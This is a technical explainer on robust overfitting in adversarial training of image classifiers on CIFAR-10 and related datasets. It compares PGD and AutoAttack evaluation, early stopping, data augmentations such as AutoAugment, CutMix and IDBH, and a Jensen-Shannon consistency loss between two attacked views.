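# Data augmentation and consistency regularisation against robust overfitting in adversarial training

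## What is robust overfitting, and how is it measured?

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by amounts too small for a person to notice. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training is the main defence. At every training step, an attack alters the images to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered images. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, still count adversarial training among the most effective ways to make neural networks robust.

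During long adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images eventually starts to fall while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this decline robust overfitting. It is mostly absent from ordinary training. Data augmentation counters it by varying the training images more. Consistency regularisation penalises the classifier when its predictions differ between two attacked, differently augmented views of one image. How much either remedy seems to help depends on the attack, the training objective and the measure of overfitting.

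### Perturbation budgets and the min-max problem

Let x be an image, stored as d numbers between 0 and 1, and let y be its label. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The attacker adds a perturbation δ and must keep its size within the perturbation budget ε. Three norms are in common use for measuring that size:

- ℓ∞: the largest single change, max |δᵢ|
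- ℓ2: the ordinary length of δ, the square root of Σ δᵢ²
- ℓ1: the sum of all changes, Σ |δᵢ|

The usual CIFAR-10 budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker shift each of an image's 3,072 numbers by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A common ℓ2 budget is 128/255, about 0.5. Neither budget permits every change the other does. Shifting every number by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, over three times the ℓ2 budget, while using the whole ℓ2 budget on one number shifts it by 128 brightness steps, sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ1 budget of 2000/255 can turn seven numbers from fully dark to fully bright. Training against one norm therefore leaves many attacks in the other norms uncovered.

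Adversarial training is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, whose output is a probability for each class; n is the number of training images; p is the norm (∞, 2 or 1); and the loss 𝓛 grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the worst perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). For the ℓ∞ norm, PGD starts from a random δ inside the budget and repeats

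$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ𝓛 gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the sign function reduces each of its entries to plus or minus one, and α is the step size. The projection Π_ε moves any entry of the perturbation outside the interval from −ε to ε to the nearest endpoint. PGD-k takes k such steps. Rice and colleagues trained with PGD-10 and α = 2/255, so ten steps can move an entry by up to 20/255, more than the permitted interval's width of 16/255. Each update of the weights requires ten extra gradient computations.

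### Standard AT, TRADES and MART

The simplest choice of loss is cross-entropy, CE, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. This is standard AT, the method of Madry and colleagues, and some papers call it PGD-AT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AT}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Standard AT never uses the clean image as such. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, fits the clean image and adds a penalty for any change that the attack makes to the prediction:

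$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TRADES}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\beta\cdot\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. The weight β sets the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and robustness. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) use the original value of 6 in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*. The attack in TRADES searches for the δ that changes the prediction most, regardless of the label.

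MART starts from an objection by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*: an adversarial example makes sense only for an image that the classifier gets right in the first place, yet adversarial training attacks all images alike. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) recounts their experiment. They took a PGD-trained network with 87% training accuracy, set aside the 13% of training images that it misclassified, and set aside an equal number that it classified correctly. Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during training cut the final robustness drastically, while leaving the correctly classified ones unattacked made little difference. MART accordingly puts more weight on images that the network gets wrong:

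$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MART}}=\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\gamma\,\big(1-f_\theta^{(y)}(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)=-\log f_\theta^{(y)}(x+\delta)-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}f_\theta^{(k)}(x+\delta)\Big)$$

Here f^(y) is the predicted probability of the true label, and δ comes from the same cross-entropy attack as in standard AT. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, adds a term to cross-entropy. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) explains that this term widens the margin between the true class and the most probable wrong class. The factor 1 − f^(y)(x) sets each image's weight, so an image whose clean version gets probability 0.9 for the true label has a weight of 0.1, and one with probability 0.2 has a weight of 0.8. Tack and colleagues set γ, the overall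 strength of the penalty, to 6.

### PGD-k and AutoAttack as tests

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. An attack can miss perturbations that would fool the network, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes a vulnerable network look robust.

PGD takes little compute and is often adequate, but *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces some failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step, the loss soon stops rising, so more iterations add little. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. On one published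 CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 79.67% under an improved PGD attack on cross-entropy but 40.22% under a fuller set of attacks.

That fuller set is AutoAttack. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from ratios of logit differences, run against nine wrong classes in turn (logits are the network's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities, and rescaling them leaves this loss unchanged)
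- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for nine wrong classes
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from published defences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 points. A CIFAR-10 model from Rice and colleagues fell from 58% to 53.42%. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but did not claim that it finds every adversarial example. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists AutoAttack accuracy for each of its models, and covered more than 120 when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) described it.

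The choice of attack can change how training methods rank. Tack and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of the three objectives. At the best checkpoints, MART has the highest robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 54.74%, followed by TRADES at 53.85% and standard AT at 52.67%. Under AutoAttack, TRADES is highest at 49.32%, followed by standard AT at 47.63% and MART at 46.74%. A gain that appears only under PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

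### How Rice and colleagues found it

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer usually lowers test error, or at least does not raise it much. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Madry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under PGD-10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Clean test accuracy meanwhile rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the decline in robustness.

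They found the same pattern on other datasets. The table converts their error rates into robust test accuracies, in per cent; the last value is an average over the final five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Best | Last | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
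| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a released model instead of training one from scratch, and its final error fluctuated with a standard deviation of almost 9 points.

Robust overfitting usually begins when the learning rate is cut, but it can also begin without a cut. On SVHN, where training started with a learning rate ten times lower, robust accuracy began to decline before any cut, and after only nine epochs for the ℓ2 budget. On CIFAR-10, lowering the rate gradually made the curve smoother, but robust accuracy still declined and its peak was lower. Wider networks reached higher robust accuracy, but at every width the final model was clearly worse than the best one during training.

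Robust overfitting is also distinct from catastrophic overfitting, a failure seen in training with single-step attacks, where the network becomes robust only to the weak attack used in training and a stronger attack fools it even on the training images. Robust overfitting is a decline in robustness to the same attack used in training, and it appears only on images outside the training set.

### The best-to-last drop and the robust generalisation gap

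The best checkpoint is the saved model with the highest robust accuracy during training, and the last checkpoint is the model at the end. The best-to-last drop is the difference between their robust test accuracies. In the standard AT run of Tack and colleagues (PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255), AutoAttack accuracy was 47.63% at the best checkpoint and 40.43% at the last:

47.63 − 40.43 = 7.20 points

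The last model withstands AutoAttack on 720 fewer of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. This drop is far too large to be explained by chance differences between training runs, since the final AutoAttack accuracy of standard AT had a standard deviation of only 0.28 points over five random seeds. The size of the drop depends on the attack. Under PGD-100, the same two checkpoints score 52.67% and 44.86%, a drop of 7.81 points.

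The robust generalisation gap is a model's robust accuracy on training data minus its robust accuracy on test data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it in terms of loss, as the expected worst-case loss on the whole population of images minus the average worst-case loss on the training sample. The gap can become very large. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) cites earlier work in which a network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on its training images but did far worse on test images.

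Papers use both the gap between training and test robust accuracy and the drop in test robust accuracy as evidence of overfitting, but one can change without the other. Suppose a network scores 60% on attacked training images and 50% on attacked test images at epoch 100, then 90% and 50% at epoch 200. The gap has grown from 10 to 40 points, but the drop is zero.

Stopping training early avoids the later drop in robust test accuracy, but leaves the gap between robust training and test accuracy that existed at that point. A heavy penalty on the weights can shrink this gap by making the network worse on its training images. A network with 30% robust accuracy on both sets would have no gap but still be of little use, so both measures should be read alongside robust test accuracy.

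### Early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

Early stopping, an old technique, means keeping the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that standard AT with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This was higher than the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which had seemed a clear advance on standard AT, with the same architecture and PGD-20 test. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. None of the other remedies they tried, including augmentation, did better than early stopping when used alone. Only extra unlabelled data combined with early stopping did better.

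New methods therefore have to outperform early stopping. In the example from Tack and colleagues, the accuracy of standard AT under AutoAttack falls from 47.63% at the best checkpoint to 40.43% at the end of training. A new method that ended training at 46% would remove most of that drop but would still be worse than the best checkpoint of standard AT.

Selecting the best checkpoint on the test images tends to inflate its reported accuracy. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone is about half a point, and the highest of 200 such measurements is likely to be one where the error was favourable. If the same attack both selects and scores the checkpoint, the drop from the best checkpoint to the last also cannot be negative, even for a method that does not overfit. Rice and colleagues measured this effect by holding out 1,000 training images and selecting on those. The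 chosen model scored 53.1% on the test set, against 53.3% for the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy. A bias of 0.2 points is trivial beside a drop of 7, but it matters when two methods differ by a few tenths. Tack and colleagues assumed no validation set and selected by PGD-10 accuracy, so this bias may affect their best-checkpoint figures, though not their last-checkpoint figures.

Weight averaging is another way of deciding which weights to test. Beside the weights θ that training updates, the program keeps a running average θ̄ and changes it after every update:

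$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\eta\,\bar\theta+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

The decay rate η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 0, the average is just the latest weights. At η = 0.999, the influence of any one update halves after about 690 further updates, which is less than two epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. The average does not affect training, but it smooths out fluctuations from single updates, so it can change both the best and the last accuracy. A comparison is therefore fair only if all methods use averaging or none do.

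### Smaller budgets, milder overfitting

Most of these figures are for ε = 8/255. Wei and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Robust test accuracy declined markedly late in training at the larger budgets and much less at 2/255. They limit the claim to budgets up to 8/255 and attribute the pattern to the kinds of features a network stops using as the attack gets stronger. Because there is less lost accuracy to recover at 2/255, a remedy's gain at 8/255 is a poor guide to its gain at a small budget.

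## Can data augmentation alone prevent robust overfitting?

In experiments, data augmentation almost always shrinks the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last. Improving on the robust accuracy that early stopping gives is harder, and researchers disagreed for several years on whether augmentation alone could do it. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best-supported gain over early stopping is about two points under AutoAttack, with an augmentation that its designers tuned to the network.

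### What each augmentation does to an image

The program augments each training image before computing the attack on it. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues tried both orders in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) and found this one significantly better, because pasting over or blanking out part of the image after the attack destroys some of the perturbation.

The base augmentation pads a CIFAR-10 image by 4 pixels on every side, takes a random 32 × 32 crop of the result and flips it horizontally half of the time. Other augmentations usually come on top of it:

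- Cutout blanks out a square, often 16 × 16 pixels, at a random position. Part of the square may fall outside the image.
- Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle of random size and shape.
- MixUp blends two whole images, and their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image over another and mixes the two labels.
- AutoAugment applies combinations of simple transformations, such as rotations and colour changes. A search algorithm chose the combinations for accuracy on clean images. The full version also includes the base augmentation and Cutout.
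- RandAugment replaces that search with two settings, the number of random transformations and their common strength.
- TrivialAugment has a similar menu of transformations and no settings to tune.

For images x_a and x_b with labels y_a and y_b, MixUp computes

$$x'=\lambda x_a+(1-\lambda)x_b,\qquad y'=\lambda y_a+(1-\lambda)y_b,\qquad \lambda\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

At α = 0.2, most draws of λ lie near 0 or 1, so the blend looks much like one of the two originals. Larger values of α produce more even blends.

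### The early negative results

Rice and colleagues found that Cutout and MixUp, among other remedies, were no better than early stopping. Both reduced robust overfitting somewhat, but adding early stopping to them helped little. *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) summarises the published figures as a gain of under 0.4 points for MixUp and none for Cutout.

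Gowal and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 about augmentation beyond padding and cropping. Rebuffi and colleagues, including Gowal, later wrote that this earlier work had not investigated augmentation thoroughly. Meanwhile, the base augmentation with early stopping became the accepted baseline for any remedy against robust overfitting.

### Stronger augmentation in standard AT

Tack and colleagues questioned this conclusion. They first trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using standard AT without the random crop, the flip or both. Each removal lowered robust accuracy and worsened the overfitting. With no augmentation, robust test accuracy rose only during the first 5% of training, about ten epochs.

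They then tested Cutout and AutoAugment. With the base augmentation alone, accuracy under PGD-100 fell from 52.67% at the best checkpoint, which early stopping would keep, to 44.86% at the end of training. Adding Cutout raised the final accuracy to 49.95%, recovering 5.09 of the 7.81 points lost but remaining below the best checkpoint, in line with the earlier findings. With AutoAugment, the final accuracy was 55.18%, 2.51 points above that checkpoint.

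Adding Cutout to the base augmentation raised robust accuracy, but it still fell towards the end of training, whereas adding colour changes kept it from falling. When Tack and colleagues combined augmentations in pairs, colour jitter and Cutout were the most useful additions, which they attribute to the variety of images the two produce. However, they measured all their augmentation-only results for standard AT with PGD.

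### Weight averaging turns a steady curve into a gain

Rebuffi and colleagues instead reasoned that a running average of the weights acts much like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are pooled. An ensemble gains most when its members are equally accurate but make different mistakes. With padding and cropping alone, robust accuracy falls after the learning rate drops, so the average includes progressively worse weights. MixUp and CutMix keep robust accuracy steady, so the average includes better weights.

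They tested this with TRADES on a Wide ResNet (WRN-28-10) over 400 epochs, at ε = 8/255 and with a decay rate η of 0.999. They measured robust accuracy with Auto-PGD and a multi-target attack, which together give results within about 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. Without averaging, a network trained with CutMix reached about 52.5% robust accuracy, compared with 53.66% for padding and cropping. Averaging raised the CutMix network to 57.50% but the padding-and-cropping network only to 54.44%. In this experiment, augmentation alone did not beat early stopping, and it improved robustness only when combined with averaging.

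Rebuffi and colleagues checked the ensemble explanation in two ways. First, they compared three snapshots with nearly the same robust accuracy, saved at different times in one CutMix run. On the 10,000 test images, each snapshot made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made, so their mistakes did differ. Second, they varied the decay rate, η. With CutMix, raising it to give older weights more influence always helped. With padding and cropping, robust accuracy peaked at η = 0.9925, where the influence of an update halves after about 92 further updates, or roughly one epoch at their batch size of 512. Higher rates brought in too many weights from different stages of the decline in robust accuracy.

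Their best result was 60.07% on CIFAR-10 without external data, from a much larger network (WRN-70-16) with CutMix and averaging. The same network with padding and cropping reached 57.14%. The gain also appeared in other settings:

- For the ℓ2 budget of 128/255, robust accuracy on the WRN-28-10 rose from 72.56% to 76.12%.
- On a ResNet-18 it rose from 50.52% to 52.28%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.12% to 80.57%.
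- On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it rose from 21.83% to 23.83%.
- On SVHN it rose by only 0.49 points. The house-number images often contain several digits, which makes pasted patches a poor fit.

Not every augmentation benefited equally. With averaging, MixUp reached 55.62% and AutoAugment 55.68%, both well below CutMix. MixUp did best at α = 0.2, which keeps blends close to the original images, while Cutout and CutMix did best with large windows, 20 pixels wide. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine detail throughout the image, whereas cutting and pasting preserve it except at the patch edges. Tests of single RandAugment transformations offer some support for this. Inverting the colours cost 5 to 7 points relative to the median transformation, and reducing the number of colour levels was also harmful at the higher strength. Removing RandAugment's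 three most harmful transformations raised its score from 55.46% to 56.51%, and adding CutMix raised it further to 58.09%.

### AutoAugment under AutoAttack

Li and Spratling repeated the AutoAugment experiment with the training settings of Tack and colleagues and measured robust accuracy every ten epochs under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack. Late in training, accuracy under PGD-10 rose above the best value for the base augmentation, as Tack and colleagues had found, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed close to the base augmentation's best. AutoAugment ended at 48.71% under AutoAttack, against 48.21% for the base augmentation with early stopping. This half-point difference is not a reliable gain, because the standard deviations over three runs were 0.22 and 0.57 points respectively.

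On a much narrower network (WRN-34-1), AutoAugment did worse than the baseline, ending at 43.28% against 45.11%. The checkpoint selected as best using PGD-10 scored 42.62% under AutoAttack, lower than the last checkpoint, which made the best-to-last drop negative. Li and Spratling call the apparent gain under PGD a false security. Their appendix documents the mismatch between the two attacks but does not explain what causes it.

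AutoAugment still prevented most of the overfitting. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-18 with the base augmentation ended at 42.46% accuracy, 5.75 points below its best checkpoint, while the drop with AutoAugment was 0.44 points. However, most of AutoAugment's advantage over early stopping disappears under this stronger test.

### Why results for AutoAugment conflict

The results may conflict partly because papers use the name "AutoAugment" for different things. Tack and colleagues used the full AutoAugment, with crop, flip and Cutout. Li and Spratling suspect that some earlier papers meant only its colour and shape transformations. They also point to differences in training settings and network size.

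The effect of augmentation also depends on the training objective. Tack and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 with TRADES and measured a final accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.32% with the base augmentation and 46.03% with AutoAugment, so the stronger augmentation brought no benefit. It did significantly lower the network's confidence (the probability it assigns to its top class). They conjecture that AutoAugment's images are too hard for TRADES. This is plausible because the TRADES penalty is zero when a network makes the same prediction for every input, so low-confidence predictions can easily reduce it.

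When Tack and colleagues used the base augmentation for the first 100 epochs and AutoAugment after that, final accuracy rose to 48.50%. This schedule reduced the late decline, finishing 2.18 points above TRADES with the base augmentation throughout. It did not beat early stopping, since the best checkpoint of that baseline reached 49.32%, 0.82 points higher.

### Hardness: less overfitting, up to a price

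Li and Spratling went on to ask which properties of an augmentation matter, and separated hardness from diversity. They define hardness as a ratio of robust accuracies:

$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the augmented test images}}$$

Here M is a network adversarially trained without augmentation, and the attack is PGD-50. M's accuracy under this attack was 46.93% on the original images. An augmentation that lowers this to 45% has a hardness of 1.04, and one that lowers it to 15% has a hardness of about 3.1. They set seven levels between these values and adjusted each transformation to match. For rotation, the levels run from 3 to 31 degrees.

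They then trained a WRN-34-1 with each of twelve transformations at the available levels and averaged over five runs. To keep diversity from affecting the results, they fixed each transformation as far as possible. For example, Cutout blanked the same square throughout training.

Robust overfitting became milder as hardness increased. For a few transformations, mild hardness raised both clean and robust accuracy. At moderate hardness, clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy kept rising, and beyond a certain point both fell. Li and Spratling attribute the declines to the network's limited capacity. It can no longer fit the harder images, and the resulting loss of accuracy eventually outweighs the benefit of less overfitting. The augmentation with the smallest best-to-last drop therefore does not necessarily give the most robust network.

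The turning point depends on the network. The best Cutout square was 8 × 8 pixels for the WRN-34-1 but 20 × 20 for the PreAct-ResNet-18. This may explain why AutoAugment, which used the same settings on both, did so much worse on the narrower network.

Li and Spratling acknowledge that the measure has flaws. Shifting the image horizontally or vertically showed no clear trend with hardness, perhaps because a larger shift mostly removes background. The third level of colour reduction turned images almost grey and brought no benefit. The experiments on single transformations also rely on PGD-50, but a separate comparison of five combined augmentations, from crop and flip to TrivialAugment, used AutoAttack and showed a similar pattern.

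### Diversity: gains with little cost

To study diversity, Li and Spratling held hardness roughly constant and varied the augmentation in three respects:

- *Type.* For each image, the program picked one transformation at random from a pool. As the pool grew to ten, the best-to-last drop shrank, and final clean and robust accuracy both rose. The effect was stronger at higher hardness.
- *Position.* Cutout and a cropping method either kept one fixed position throughout training or moved at random. Random positions sharply reduced the drop and raised both accuracies at almost every level of hardness.
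- *Strength.* The program drew the strength from a narrow or a wide range with the same average. A wide range clearly reduced overfitting for Cutout, cropping and rotation. For the other transformations it had no significant effect on robustness, though it raised clean accuracy for nearly all of them.

In these tests, increasing hardness therefore became harmful past a certain point, but increasing diversity did not. Studies of ordinary training had recommended increasing both. For adversarial training, Li and Spratling recommend making diversity as high as possible and matching hardness to the network.

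### Cropshift and IDBH

They built two augmentations on this principle. Cropshift replaces the usual padding and cropping. Its strength N is the total number of rows and columns to remove, and it works as follows:

1. Divide N at random between rows and columns.
2. Divide the removed rows between top and bottom, and the removed columns between left and right.
3. Place the remaining rectangle at a random position on a black canvas of the original size.

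With N = 8, the program might remove 5 columns and 3 rows, leaving a rectangle 27 pixels wide and 29 high. The remaining content and its position vary, but the amount removed is controlled. Ordinary padding and cropping with 4 pixels can remove between 0 and 4 rows and between 0 and 4 columns.

IDBH, short for Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness, applies four layers in sequence. For the PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the settings are:

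1. A horizontal flip, with probability 0.5.
2. Cropshift with a strength between 1 and 10, with probability 0.909.
3. One colour or shape transformation, drawn from nine, at a random strength.
4. Random Erasing of 2% to 33% of the image, with probability 0.5 in the weak version and 1 in the strong version.

Li and Spratling chose the augmentation settings by a grid search over 80 combinations, separately for most networks and datasets. For the narrow WRN-34-1, they used weaker augmentation, with Cropshift strengths of 1 to 5 and no erasing.

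The table gives their robust accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for standard AT without weight averaging. For the ResNet-18, the IDBH row shows the strong version.

| Augmentation | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, last | WRN-34-1, best | WRN-34-1, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.21 | 42.46 | 45.11 | 43.84 |
| Cutout | 49.18 | 47.75 | 45.22 | 44.43 |
| CutMix | 49.73 | 48.09 | 45.10 | 44.49 |
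| AutoAugment | 49.15 | 48.71 | 42.62 | 43.28 |
| TrivialAugment | 48.83 | 48.62 | 42.06 | 41.92 |
| IDBH | 50.74 | 49.99 | 46.15 | 45.65 |

On the ResNet-18, IDBH's final robust accuracy was 1.78 points above the baseline's best checkpoint, and its best was 2.53 points above. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint also rose, from 82.50% to 83.96%. On the WRN-34-1, IDBH finished only 0.54 points above the baseline's best checkpoint, but no other augmentation in the comparison finished above it. Even Cutout, once tuned to the ResNet-18, improved the best checkpoint by about a point over the baseline's, so the early negative results may partly reflect untuned settings.

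Cropshift accounts for a modest share of the gain. When Li and Spratling replaced it with ordinary padding and cropping and retuned IDBH, the best checkpoint's score fell from 50.74% to 50.15% and the last checkpoint's from 49.99% to 49.25%.

IDBH did not always remove robust overfitting. On a wider WRN-34-10, for which it had not been tuned, robust accuracy still fell by 1.82 points, from 55.83% at the best checkpoint to 54.01% at the last, compared with 53.42% and 48.22% for the baseline. Adding weight averaging to the weak version of IDBH raised the best checkpoint to 57.70%, but the last reached only 54.10%. Combining the weak version with adversarial weight perturbation, which adversarially perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, nearly closed the gap, with 57.88% at the best checkpoint and 57.68% at the last.

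On SVHN, IDBH raised final accuracy from 40.86% to 54.09%, but the baseline used no augmentation. On Tiny-ImageNet, with settings carried over from CIFAR-10, IDBH raised final accuracy under Auto-PGD from 13.82% to 19.22%. That is still below the 20.19% of the baseline's best checkpoint, so IDBH had to be combined with early stopping to beat that checkpoint.

### An independent test of IDBH

Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with IDBH and cross-entropy. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.66% at the best checkpoint and 50.00% at the last, almost the same as Li and Spratling's figures.

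The comparison with the baseline is less direct because Liu also changed the learning-rate schedule. The baseline, which reached 47.88% at its best checkpoint and 41.07% at its last, cut the rate in steps. The IDBH run used a one-cycle schedule, in which the rate rises steadily to a maximum and then falls to zero. A network trained with that schedule and cross-entropy, apparently with the base augmentation, ended at 45.19%. On these figures, the schedule accounts for about 4.1 points of the improvement in final accuracy and IDBH for about 4.8. The final IDBH network is still 2.12 points above the early-stopped baseline.

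Liu also tested Random Erasing alone with the stepwise schedule. Final accuracy rose from 41.07% to 45.52%, but the best checkpoint's accuracy fell from 47.88% to 47.55%. Rice and colleagues had seen the same pattern with Cutout.

### Other datasets and contrary findings

*Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) compares five augmentation methods, applying them with increasing probability. New methods improved adversarial robustness only when combined with classical ones such as flips and rotations, and reduced it when used alone. The probability of augmentation also had a significant effect. The abstract does not specify whether the models were adversarially trained, so these findings may not carry over to robust overfitting. They are consistent with the IDBH results, since IDBH includes flips and crops on CIFAR-10 and its weak and strong versions differ only in how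 often they erase part of an image.

Results on unbalanced data are more favourable. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have many images and others very few. RoBal, an earlier method for such data, had seemed free of robust overfitting. Yue, Mou and colleagues traced this to RoBal's code, which cut the learning rate so fast after epoch 60 that the network almost stopped learning. With the schedule described in the RoBal paper, robust accuracy declined as usual.

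They then trained a ResNet-18 with a loss that corrects for class sizes and tried seven augmentations, including MixUp, Cutout, CutMix and AutoAugment. Each reduced the overfitting and raised robust accuracy above that of the best checkpoint from the run that used none of them. These results come from training curves measured with PGD-20, the kind of test that had overstated AutoAugment's advantage on balanced data.

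Yue and colleagues also credit diversity. When they restricted RandAugment to a single transformation, only contrast changes improved robustness, and three of the others made it clearly worse.

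## How does the consistency loss between two attacked views work?

Stronger augmentation gives the network more varied images, but the training loss still treats each augmented copy separately. Tack and colleagues' consistency loss links two attacked copies of the same image.

The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns partly from images without labels. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trace it in *Robust Alignment* to the assumption that a slight change to an image, such as a random crop, should not change the prediction. Testing that assumption requires two versions of an image but no label. Adversarial training has labels, so it adds the consistency loss to the usual loss.

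### One training step

For an image x with label y, one training step has five parts:

1. Draw two augmentations, T₁ and T₂, independently from the same family. In the main experiments this family is the full AutoAugment.
2. Attack each augmented copy separately with PGD-10. This gives one perturbation, δ₁, for T₁(x) and another, δ₂, for T₂(x).
3. Compute the cross-entropy on each attacked view and average the two values.
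4. Divide the logits for both attacked views by the temperature τ, apply the softmax, and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) between the two resulting predictions.
5. Multiply the divergence by a weight λ and add it to the average cross-entropy. The sum, averaged over the batch, is the loss that gradient descent reduces.

For standard AT, the full objective for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(T_i(x)+\delta_i),\,y\big)+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{JS}\Big(\hat f_\theta\big(T_1(x)+\delta_1;\tau\big)\,\big\|\,\hat f_\theta\big(T_2(x)+\delta_2;\tau\big)\Big)$$

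Here f̂(·; τ) is the network's prediction after the division by τ. The temperature affects only the divergence, not the cross-entropy. Each attack is optimised to raise only the cross-entropy. The attacks run independently, so they may push the two views towards different wrong classes, which makes the penalty large. Tack and colleagues want the attack directions to match because they regard an attack's direction as information about the image itself.

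The experiments use τ = 0.5 throughout and λ = 1 in every case except TRADES and MART on a large network (WRN-34-10), where λ = 2.

### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

Let p and q be two predictions, each a list of class probabilities that sum to 1, and let m be their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, one from each prediction to the average:

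$$\mathrm{JS}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{m_k}$$

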